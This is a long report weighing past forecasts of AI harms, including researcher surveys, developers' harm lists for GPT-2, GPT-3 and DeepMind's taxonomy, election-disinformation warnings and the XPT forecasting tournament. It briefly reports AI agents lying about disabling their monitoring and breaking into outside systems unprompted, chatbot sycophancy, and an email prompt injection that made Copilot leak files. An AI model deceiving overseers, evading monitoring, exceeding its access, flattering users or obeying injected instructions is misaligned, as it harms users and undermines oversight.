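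Another 2023 question asked whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Grace and colleagues report that 26% of respondents called this very unlikely and another 35% unlikely. An agent that lies about disabling its monitoring is evidence for their view, but one false denial does not show how typical systems behave, and 2028 has not arrived.

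The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues came closest to asking about damage from such behaviour by a fixed date. Its experts estimated that AI misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, had about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if developers and governments carried on as before. They put the chance at 9% with practical precautions. They also estimated the chance of smaller harms, but even "substantial" harm started at one casualty or $1 million in losses. The companies have not reported damage on that scale, so the incidents do not show whether these forecasts are right either.

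No survey described here included a question on whether, by a stated year, an AI model would enter an outside organisation's systems without permission or switch off its own monitoring. Researchers could easily have written either question in 2023, and the disclosures of 2026 would have resolved both.

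## Language models: the harms their developers listed

The surveys of AI researchers mostly asked about the field as a whole, but researchers can also try to foresee the harms of their own work. They understand that work better than anyone else but may be inclined to judge it kindly. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities about the unintended consequences of their research. All 20 said that anticipating such consequences was important, but none did it proactively. Eighteen had seen their work have unintended effects, during testing or after release. One put a demonstration online expecting little interest, and the public sent it more than a million inputs that exposed its weaknesses.

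The researchers Do and colleagues interviewed knew of no established method for anticipating consequences. They also had little experience of doing so, worked with few people from other backgrounds and felt pressure to publish quickly. Do and colleagues connect this pressure with Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest". Some researchers relied on university ethics boards, although American rules bar these boards from considering a study's wider effects on society. Others assumed that good intentions made harm unlikely. The interviews show how rarely these researchers tried to foresee harm, but don't measure how accurately they would have predicted it.

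### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 statements and found an average length of 169 words. About 10% of papers, and 25% of those on theory, effectively opted out, for instance with a statement such as "not applicable". Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times, though this is a crude measure of what authors discussed. In 2021 the conference replaced the requirement with a checklist.

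*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports that, of 300 statements, 24% discussed bias, 19% privacy, 10% the environment, 6% work and 6% the media, including faked images. These percentages don't show how likely the researchers thought each harm was. Many who mentioned bias or privacy were explaining how their work would help, and someone with a new optimisation method has little reason to discuss faked images.

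Only 10% of the statements included any timing, which was rarely more specific than "immediate" or "long run", so almost none of their warnings could ever be shown to be false alarms. Denials of any harm are easier to refute. One team wrote that its work "does not have any negative societal impacts", which a single documented harm would disprove.

### Three lists of harms

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model announced in 2020. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, so it can also write. OpenAI had already published warnings about GPT-3's predecessor, and in 2021 a group of researchers, mostly at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published a much longer list of possible harms.

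OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs. The company at first withheld the full model because it feared that people would use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive and fake content, and automate spam and phishing. It released larger versions in stages over the next nine months. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain the reasons for the staged release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

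*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, repeated several of these warnings. It added the abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and pretexting, which means inventing a story to trick someone. It also discussed bias and energy use.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues described 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated", which separates harms that were already known from predictions. A later version of their taxonomy, reprinted in *The AI risk repository* (2024), kept these labels.

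In the table, "not listed" means the authors did not single out the harm, and "in passing" means they mentioned it while discussing something else.

| Harm | GPT-2, 2019 | GPT-3, 2020 | DeepMind, 2021 | Evidence by 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spam | Predicted | Predicted | Scams anticipated | AI-written spam is common; its effect on losses is unclear |
| Cheating in education | In passing | Predicted | In passing | Common |
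| Biased output | Named | Named and tested | Observed | Common in tests; harder to trace to individual losses |
| Privacy leaks | Not listed | Not listed | Leaks observed, inference anticipated | Yes, often through ordinary software faults |
| Overreliance on humanlike systems | Not listed | Not listed | Anticipated | Overreliance is common; the role of humanlike behaviour is less clear |
| Emotional dependence | Not listed | Not listed | In passing | Some users affected; cause and scale disputed |
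| Excessive flattery | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Security failures of agents | In passing | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

### The alarm over GPT-2

OpenAI's announcement was probably a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. When the company released the full model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The following spring, when its researchers wrote the GPT-3 paper, they had still found no successful misuse by the low- and mid-skilled groups they monitored. The best-known abuse was a demonstration in which a Harvard student used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance, more than half of all those submitted, and then withdrew them.

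The staged release did little to prevent the feared harm. Students at Brown University had published a similar model before OpenAI released its own, and, as with recombinant DNA, the harm did not follow once the restrictions ended.

However, OpenAI had worded its warning to cover "systems like GPT-2", and most of the misuses it described became common with later models. Solaiman and colleagues also expected someone to eventually build an easy-to-use public service for generating text, which unskilled people could misuse, but they could not say when. OpenAI itself launched such a service in June 2020, although it vetted early customers.

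### Spam and cheating

The prediction about spam came true on a large scale. Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam that Barracuda detected in April 2025, compared with almost none before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The share was only 14% for more carefully targeted messages that impersonate a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. These figures do not show that victims lost more money.

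Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to make scams more persuasive rather than cheaper, because sending mass emails was already cheap. In the 2024 phishing experiment, however, AI was no more persuasive than human experts, so its main advantage was that it needed less labour.

The length at which a paper discusses a harm is a poor guide to the harm's size, as cheating shows. The GPT-3 paper mentioned it only as "fraudulent academic essay writing" in a list of misuses, and Weidinger and colleagues gave it one sentence. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reported that workshop participants expected changes to essay writing and marking. In a British survey in early 2025, 88% of undergraduates said they had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Much of this use was permitted, such as asking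 for an explanation of a concept, but 18% said they had put AI-written text directly into their work.

British universities recorded about 5 proven cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before. These figures miss most of the cheating. When researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted AI-written exam answers, markers failed to flag 94% of them. It is less clear whether more students now cheat. In surveys at a few American high schools, about the same share of students admitted to cheating before and after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that AI at first replaced older methods.

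Software that detects AI writing has created another problem. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, and warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose that a detector is right about 95% of AI-written essays and 95% of human ones, and that one essay in ten is AI-written. The share of accused students who are innocent is then

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

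Detectors of AI-generated text can be less accurate for some groups. In a 2023 study, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated.

### Bias, privacy and overreliance

Developers needed little foresight to list bias as a harm, because researchers had already measured it. OpenAI's tests found that GPT-3 associated 83% of 388 occupations more strongly with men than with women. Language models were still biased in 2024, when researchers at the University of Washington used three of them to rank CVs that differed only in the name. The models favored names associated with white people 85% of the time. This was an experiment, not a study of real hiring, and few people ever learn that they missed out on a job because of a model's bias.

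The record on privacy is mixed. Weidinger and colleagues described how models can repeat personal details from their training data, and cited a Korean chatbot that had disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers. In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to reveal personal details from its training data by asking it to repeat one word forever. But several of the larger leaks did not come from training data. A software fault in March 2023 exposed payment details of about 1% of ChatGPT's paying subscribers, and in 2025 search engines listed more than 370,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Grok had shared by link.

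The developers also anticipated that models would infer private facts from ordinary writing. Two years later, researchers in Zurich showed that GPT-4 could use people's Reddit comments to guess traits such as where they lived, with up to 85% accuracy. This confirms that models have the capability, but it is little evidence of how often anyone uses it to cause harm.

The DeepMind team argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to depend on it. Many lawyers have since relied too heavily on chatbots. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and by the end of 2025 one researcher had collected more than 500 court cases worldwide involving invented material. The number rose as the models became more accurate, which fits the team's argument,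 but many more lawyers were also using them. There is little sign that the lawyers were misled because the chatbot seemed human, and they may have trusted the text because it looked like legal research.

### Dependence, flattery and hijacked agents

The DeepMind team came close to predicting emotional dependence. In one of their invented examples, an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the chatbot falsely claims to be a qualified therapist. They also mentioned "companionship agents" as a possible product and "addictive applications" as a possible use of what people reveal in conversation. But the harms they described were misplaced trust, disappointment and loss of privacy, rather than people becoming attached to a chatbot and withdrawing from others.

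OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. In a four-week study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers had not assigned people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. Several families have sued chatbot companies after suicides, including the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

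None of the three lists included flattery as a harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it praised even users' bad ideas. A study later that year found that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did. In its experiments, flattering answers made participants more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make peace.

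Flattery was hard to foresee from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. Developers later also trained chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward flattery because people tend to like being agreed with. The GPT-3 paper mentioned learning goals from humans as a promising way to improve models but did not discuss this side effect. Still, in September 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra warned that training on human approval could produce "sycophants".

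The security problem arises when a language model can act as well as write. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them. In 2025 researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's files without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the fault and said no customers had been affected. Solaiman and colleagues noted in 2019 that GPT-2 was vulnerable to "malicious prompts" and that future products would have to allow for this, but they were thinking of hostile users rather than instructions hidden in documents. Their comment also doesn't cover the incidents disclosed in 2026, in which agents broke into outside systems without an attacker's instructions.

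Counting agents as a miss for the DeepMind team would be harsh, because the team excluded risks that depended on specific applications or on abilities several years away. They also wrote that they had probably overlooked risks that would become apparent only with time.

The omissions could reflect the developers' interests, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI had no chatbot to sell in 2020. OpenAI's lists are mostly about what outsiders might do with its models, whereas flattery and dependence can come from a product that people enjoy using. Ashurst and colleagues mention that researchers may have an incentive to focus on risks that do not threaten their employers. But the DeepMind team also listed inequality, worse jobs and energy use, none of which was convenient for Google.

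### How a longer list catches more harms

The DeepMind team listed disinformation, scams, malicious code, and surveillance or censorship as malicious uses, and labelled all four "anticipated". Each now has at least one documented case. For example, in February 2025 OpenAI closed accounts that had used ChatGPT to help develop a tool for monitoring protests in Western countries, apparently for Chinese security services. Because all four uses have occurred, the list doesn't show whether the team could tell likely misuses from unlikely ones.

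A longer list will, on average, include more of the harms that occur, even if its author has no foresight. Suppose a technology could cause 100 harms and 30 of them will occur. An author who lists 20 of the 100 at random will include 6 of those 30 on average, while one who lists 80 at random will include 24.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Harms listed | 20 | 80 |
| Listed harms that occur, on average | 6 | 24 |
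| Share of the 30 actual harms caught | 20% | 80% |
| Share of listed harms that occur | 30% | 30% |
| Share of unlisted harms that occur | 30% | 30% |

The long list includes four times as many of the harms that occur, but on both lists a listed harm is no more likely to occur than an unlisted one. The long list doesn't help readers choose between harms, and neither did the panel in the earlier example, which predicted all 20.

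Broad wording, like length, makes a list of harms more likely to score well. OpenAI's researchers introduced their examples by writing that language models could assist "any socially harmful activity that relies on generating text". That description covers every harm involving text, so it was certain to score well.

The developers were more informative about timing. In the GPT-3 paper, they judged that the threat from low- and mid-skilled criminals was "not immediate", but that much more reliable models could change this. They also reported that state-backed groups might not yet find the models worth a large investment. Both judgements look sound. Reports of criminals using ChatGPT began within weeks of its release, which came two and a half years after the paper. In early 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI identified Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean groups that were using it, mostly for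 routine tasks. "Immediate" has no exact meaning, but the forecast would have been wrong if criminals had adopted GPT-3 in the summer of 2020.

### Lists as guides to precaution

The developers can reply that they never meant their lists as forecasts. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they concentrated on harms "to stimulate efforts to study and mitigate them", not because they thought the harms outweighed the benefits. Weidinger and colleagues likewise hoped to guide action on problems that people could identify in advance. A long list is sensible for that purpose, because a false alarm may waste only a few days of testing, while an omission may leave millions of users unprotected.

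A list with this aim should be judged by whether it led to precautions that worked. Work on bias offers a partial test, although researchers had been studying the problem before any of these lists appeared. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that training on human feedback had made models speak much more positively about Black Americans when asked about them directly. The same models still matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Developers had reduced the bias that was easiest to notice, so someone who checked only for offensive statements would have thought the precaution had worked.

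Even as a guide to precaution, a list of risks is incomplete without some idea of their likelihood and scale, because nobody can work equally hard on 21 risks. Participants in the workshop reported in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* faced this problem when they asked whether to worry more about companies and criminals producing large amounts of cheap spam or about governments producing persuasive disinformation. OpenAI's lists included both dangers, so the participants could not use them to decide which deserved more time.

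## Election disinformation: the warnings for 2024

On 10 January 2024 the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting in Davos, published a survey whose respondents ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, an unusually short deadline for such a warning. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads deliberately, while misinformation may be an honest mistake. Nearly half the world's population could vote in elections around that time, and ChatGPT was just over a year old. Those two years have passed, as have the American midterm elections of November 2026.

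### What the respondents rated

For its *Global Risks Report 2024*, the World Economic Forum surveyed its own network of people from universities, business, government and civil society in September and early October 2023. It received 1,852 responses and kept 1,490, after removing duplicates and any that took less than two minutes. Only 1,312 people rated the severity of at least one risk. Nobody is an expert on all 34 risks on the list, which ranged from labour shortages to climate tipping points.

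"Severity" meant the likely impact on people, the economy or environmental resources worldwide, scored from 1 to 7. The organisers ranked the risks by average score. Like concern ratings, these scores can reflect both how likely a harm is and how much damage it would do, so a risk's rank does not correspond to any particular probability of harm.

The World Economic Forum came closer to measuring likelihood with another question, which asked respondents to choose up to five risks from a list of 20 as the most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024. AI-generated misinformation came second, after extreme weather, and was chosen by 53% of respondents. Choosing a risk meant only that a respondent thought it more likely than most of the others on the list.

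The World Economic Forum (2024), which organised the survey, wrote in a summary of the results that false information "may radically disrupt" elections in several countries. As in the nanotechnology survey, "may" makes the statement almost impossible to refute. The ranking also covered false information made without AI.

In 2024, the International Panel on the Information Environment surveyed about 400 researchers, and nearly two-thirds expected the information environment to get worse. This forecast is also hard to score, because "worse" could mean anything from more spam to a stolen election.

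### What researchers counted in 2024

TechInformed reports that by May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, had found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* reports that the researchers counted 16 confirmed viral fakes in Britain during that summer's campaigns and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined.

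Most of the British fakes came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking, according to Sam Stockwell's Open Forum article *No anarchy in the UK*. A Russian-linked operation used chatbots to rewrite real news stories, but it often left its instructions to the chatbot in the text, and few people engaged with the results. The fakes still did some harm, as their targets suffered more online abuse and some viewers could not tell whether the material was genuine.

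The institute found considerably more AI disinformation in the American presidential campaign, though it still called the amount moderate. *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a summary of the study by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes how researchers tracked three of the best-known deepfakes, or realistic AI-made fakes. The ten most influential accounts that shared a parody video of Kamala Harris all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans and showed no sign of being bots. Another fake showed a Secret Service agent smiling during an attempt on Donald Trump's life. Three of the ten most influential accounts that shared it belonged to news organisations and one to a fact-checker. Media coverage that identified it as fake also helped it spread.

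Tracking who shared a video does not show whether it changed anyone's vote. The researchers thought the fakes had more likely reinforced existing opinions. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) concludes that there was little evidence of a measurable effect on the American result, and that researchers need better access to social media companies' data.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed evidence from many countries and argued that people had overestimated AI's influence on elections. The table shows some of the counts they collected.

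| Where | What people examined | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Material checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Misinformation identified by fact-checkers during elections | Less than 1% |
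| Several countries | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |

These shares probably understate how much people used AI, because fact-checkers are more likely to examine a fake video than a short written comment. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University paper (Linvill and Warren, 2024), describes at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to real users about American elections. Few of those replies would have reached a fact-checker. Low shares also don't rule out a single influential fake, although they make it less likely that AI fakes flooded whole campaigns.

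### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

The best-known example of a fake that may have influenced an election appeared while the World Economic Forum was still collecting survey responses. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording went viral in which a pro-European party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody knows how many votes the recording changed, because the winning side's pro-Russian message was already popular and many Slovaks distrusted their institutions.

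In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. Carr and Köhler, writing for the Munich Security Conference, put the number at up to 25,000 and note that people quickly uncovered the deception. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate.

Romania is the closest match to the warning about disrupted elections. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, won the first round of the presidential election after a surge of support on TikTok. The constitutional court annulled the result, and Romanians voted again the following May. The court's ruling mentioned AI, but the intelligence documents released beforehand mainly described coordinated accounts and paid influencers. Journalists later reported that a mainstream party had unwittingly paid for part of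 the promotion of Georgescu. Online manipulation therefore disrupted an election, at least in the court's view, but AI does not seem to have been essential. The warning was also about "several" elections, and this was only one.

### How much AI can persuade

Simon and Altay were sceptical before 2024, mainly because campaigns of any kind rarely change many votes. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on American general elections was zero. In another experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found only very small effects on turnout.

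The strongest evidence against them comes from experiments with chatbots. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* describes several, held around the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, in which a short conversation shifted preferences more than professional campaign videos do. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The shifts in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

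The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, which few voters do in real life. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew poll from October 2026 in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about that year's election. If all of them had moved 4 points in the same direction, the average preference among all adults would have moved 0.08 × 4, or about 0.3 points. That could matter in an extremely close race. But people mostly asked chatbots factual questions, and a shift of that size would have required different chatbots to favour the same side.

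People's accounts of being persuaded are much less reliable. In one survey, 48% of Americans said political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. Simon and Altay note that studies based on such self-reports find far larger effects than studies that measure attitudes after people see a message.

### From 2025 to the midterms

The two-year ranking also covered 2025. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes more sophisticated fakes that year, along with financial scams and attempts to discourage voting. In October, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race, but she won with 63% of the vote.

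By the 2026 midterms, American campaigns were using AI openly and on a large scale. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) reported in early October that many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI. A later count by the Wesleyan Media Project found more than 220 AI-generated ads (Raw Story, *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads*, 2026).

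The advertisements did not sway voters, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). James Talarico, one of the candidates most often targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. His victory is weak evidence by itself, because Republicans did badly across the country and he might have won by more without the fakes. A better test would compare results in places where the advertisements ran with results in similar places where they didn't.

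Chatbots had a mixed record as sources of information. Bode and Groome report a study in which most of the chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were 92% to 95% accurate, though accuracy was lower in Spanish. In tests by the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. But Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own.

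The warnings continued despite the record of 2024. In October 2026 The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) repeated them for the midterms. Some experts had also begun to stress the risk that voters would doubt genuine material as well as believe fakes (Walker, 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*). That doubt would be harder to check than a changed election result.

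### Was the warning a false alarm?

Many researchers and journalists now think people exaggerated the danger AI posed to the 2024 elections. Simon and Altay quote an expert working group whose members all admitted they had expected AI to play a bigger role. Calvet-Bademunt, who works for a free-speech organisation, argues that the evidence did not justify the level of fear and that laws based on that fear have drawbacks. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California ban on deceptive election deepfakes because it violated free speech.

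To establish that the warning was a false alarm, its critics must show that researchers would have noticed the predicted damage. They have a good case that very large effects would have been noticed. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the results would have differed visibly from the polls. However, polls often miss by two or three points. Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by about 29,000 votes, so the result would have changed if about 15,000 of the state's 3.4 million voters, or 0.4%, had switched sides. No poll could detect a change that small. Simon and Altay accept that the evidence does not rule out subtler effects.

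The critics' evidence is also more about AI than about false information in general. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* describes Trump's repeated false claim about noncitizens voting, and reports that by October 2024 more than half of Americans were concerned about noncitizens voting. Ordinary falsehoods may have done considerable damage that year even if AI did little.

Others reply that the main harm is a slow loss of trust. Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright (2024), in *Disconnected from reality*, object that most analysis has looked at the effect of individual fakes. Some politicians have exploited uncertainty about what is real, as when Trump falsely claimed that a real crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated. A small German experiment found that seeing deepfakes made people trust all kinds of media less.

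Testing the claim about trust would require a measure of trust chosen in advance and a way to separate AI's effect from everything else that affects trust. The available polls provide neither. The share of Americans who told Gallup they trusted the news media fell from 32% in 2023 to 28% in 2025, but it had been falling for decades. Pew found that the share of voters who thought the elections had been run well rose from 59% in 2020 to 88% in 2024. Most of that increase came from Trump's supporters, whose candidate had won this time. Swings of that size could hide a gradual effect of AI, so the claim remains unproven.

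A third explanation is that the warning defeated itself by prompting people to prevent the harm. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, counted at least six Russian operations against the 2024 American elections. FDD (2024) credits the country with great progress against foreign influence since 2016. The German Marshall Fund's *Interference Interrupted* describes how federal officials ran exercises for election staff and helped local offices obtain government web addresses. This work may have prevented some attacks, but, as with the Y2K repairs, testing that claim requires a comparison with less protected cases.

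The 2026 midterms provide a rough comparison with 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and cut the federal cybersecurity agency's work on elections. If those defences had been holding back a major threat in 2024, it should have been more visible in 2026, when AI was also much more capable. No major disruption of the midterms is known. The comparison is imperfect, because technology companies were still looking for foreign operations. Ahmed describes one that OpenAI stopped in 2026, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets. Some outlets had already published them.

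The evidence therefore suggests that the specific warning about AI disrupting several elections was a false alarm, though it was loosely worded. Ranking false information first also looks too high by the survey's own definition of severity, since armed conflicts killed roughly 160,000 people in 2024 and nobody has traced comparable harm to false information. Someone who blames propaganda for part of those deaths could still defend the ranking.

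### The survey's earlier record

The same survey has missed large harms before. The edition of January 2020, published as COVID-19 was starting to spread, left infectious disease out of the ten most likely risks and ranked it tenth for impact. The low likelihood ranking was not necessarily a mistake, because pandemics on that scale are rare, but readers who prepared only for the top few risks would have been unprepared for this one. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges that the survey two years earlier had "overlooked" armed conflict as a leading short-term risk, whereas respondents chose it as the top current risk for 2025. A longer record is hard to calculate because the questions keep changing. In 2016 respondents rated likelihood and impact separately, according to Zurich's *Global risks landscape 2017*, whereas the 2023 survey combined them in a single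 severity score. A year later the organisers also changed the question about current crises, allowing respondents to choose only one risk instead of up to five.

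## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: forecasts that were scored

Unlike the World Economic Forum's respondents, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave numerical forecasts of outcomes that were defined in detail. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the tournament in 2022 and asked about AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. By mid-2025 the institute could score the forecasts on 38 of the questions.

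### Who took part and how

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and these had built theirs mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years. The organisers found the experts through universities, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They used "expert" broadly, and eight of the 14 biological risk specialists were graduate students.

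Neither group was a random sample. Readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cite figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that three superforecasters had declined to take part because they did not take the risks seriously.

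*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise them. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts to argue and revise again. Finally, everyone read other teams' forecasts and reasoning and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this.

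### Rewards for forecasts about 2100

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030. They also paid participants whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful. Few participants would live to collect a prize for accuracy about 2100, so for the longer-range questions the organisers asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. If participants expect the others to look hard for the right answer, they can best predict the group's forecasts by doing the same.

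This method also rewards shared mistakes. If the true chance of a disaster were 10% but nearly everyone thought it was 1%, a participant who knew both facts would win the prize by predicting 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower chances of catastrophe and extinction. This supports the lower figures only if people who are good at predicting colleagues are also good at predicting disasters. The superforecasters outscored the experts mainly by predicting other superforecasters' answers, which may only mean that they knew how their colleagues think.

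### The disagreement about 2100

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. "Catastrophe" meant that at least a tenth of humanity would die within five years. "Extinction" included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Where the table names a particular cause, the experts are specialists in that field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
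|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same |

The two groups agreed closely about asteroids and other natural causes, where scientists can estimate a base rate from millions of years of evidence. They disagreed about new technologies, which have no such record.

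After months of argument, AI specialists and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the chance of extinction from AI. The specialists' estimate fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the specialists' figure went from 12 times as high to about eight times as high. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for disease and nuclear weapons. As with the nanotechnology ratings, some of the disagreement may reflect a general attitude to danger.

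Choosing between the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts can change a policy conclusion. Clancy weighed the benefits of faster science against the danger that it will help people engineer deadly viruses. He estimated that the experts' answers implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. With the superforecasters' figures, only someone who placed an enormous value on humanity's distant future would oppose speeding up science.

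Even the rough size of these probabilities depends on how researchers ask for them. The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median for extinction by 2100 was 5%. When the organisers later showed the same people the known chances of some rare events, the median fell to one in 15 million. The lower figure isn't necessarily better, because some people in a follow-up survey simply chose the lowest example on the list. When Karger described the experiment in 2024, the organisers had not yet tried it on experts or superforecasters.

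Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, but anyone can check whether a group's answers are consistent. The median specialist in biological risk gave an 8% chance that, by 2050, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, within five years. Yet the same group's median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. The answers could be consistent if the specialists mainly feared accidents, or if different specialists answered the two questions. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of how a disaster would happen. Some may also have had in mind a route the questions did not cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

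### Scoring the first 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes. Experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

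Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public. That sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the third percentile. This is better evidence of forecasting skill than any of the expert surveys provides, though the participants had probably also worked much harder on their answers.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules that require no knowledge of the subject: predict no change, or extend the recent trend. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

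These rules can be hard to beat. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The International Energy Agency had given about the same figure in 2022, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. Medians do well because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but they can't correct an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction.

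The no-change rule can never predict the first disaster of a new kind, so its success isn't a reason to use it to forecast disasters.

### Too low on AI, too high on climate technology

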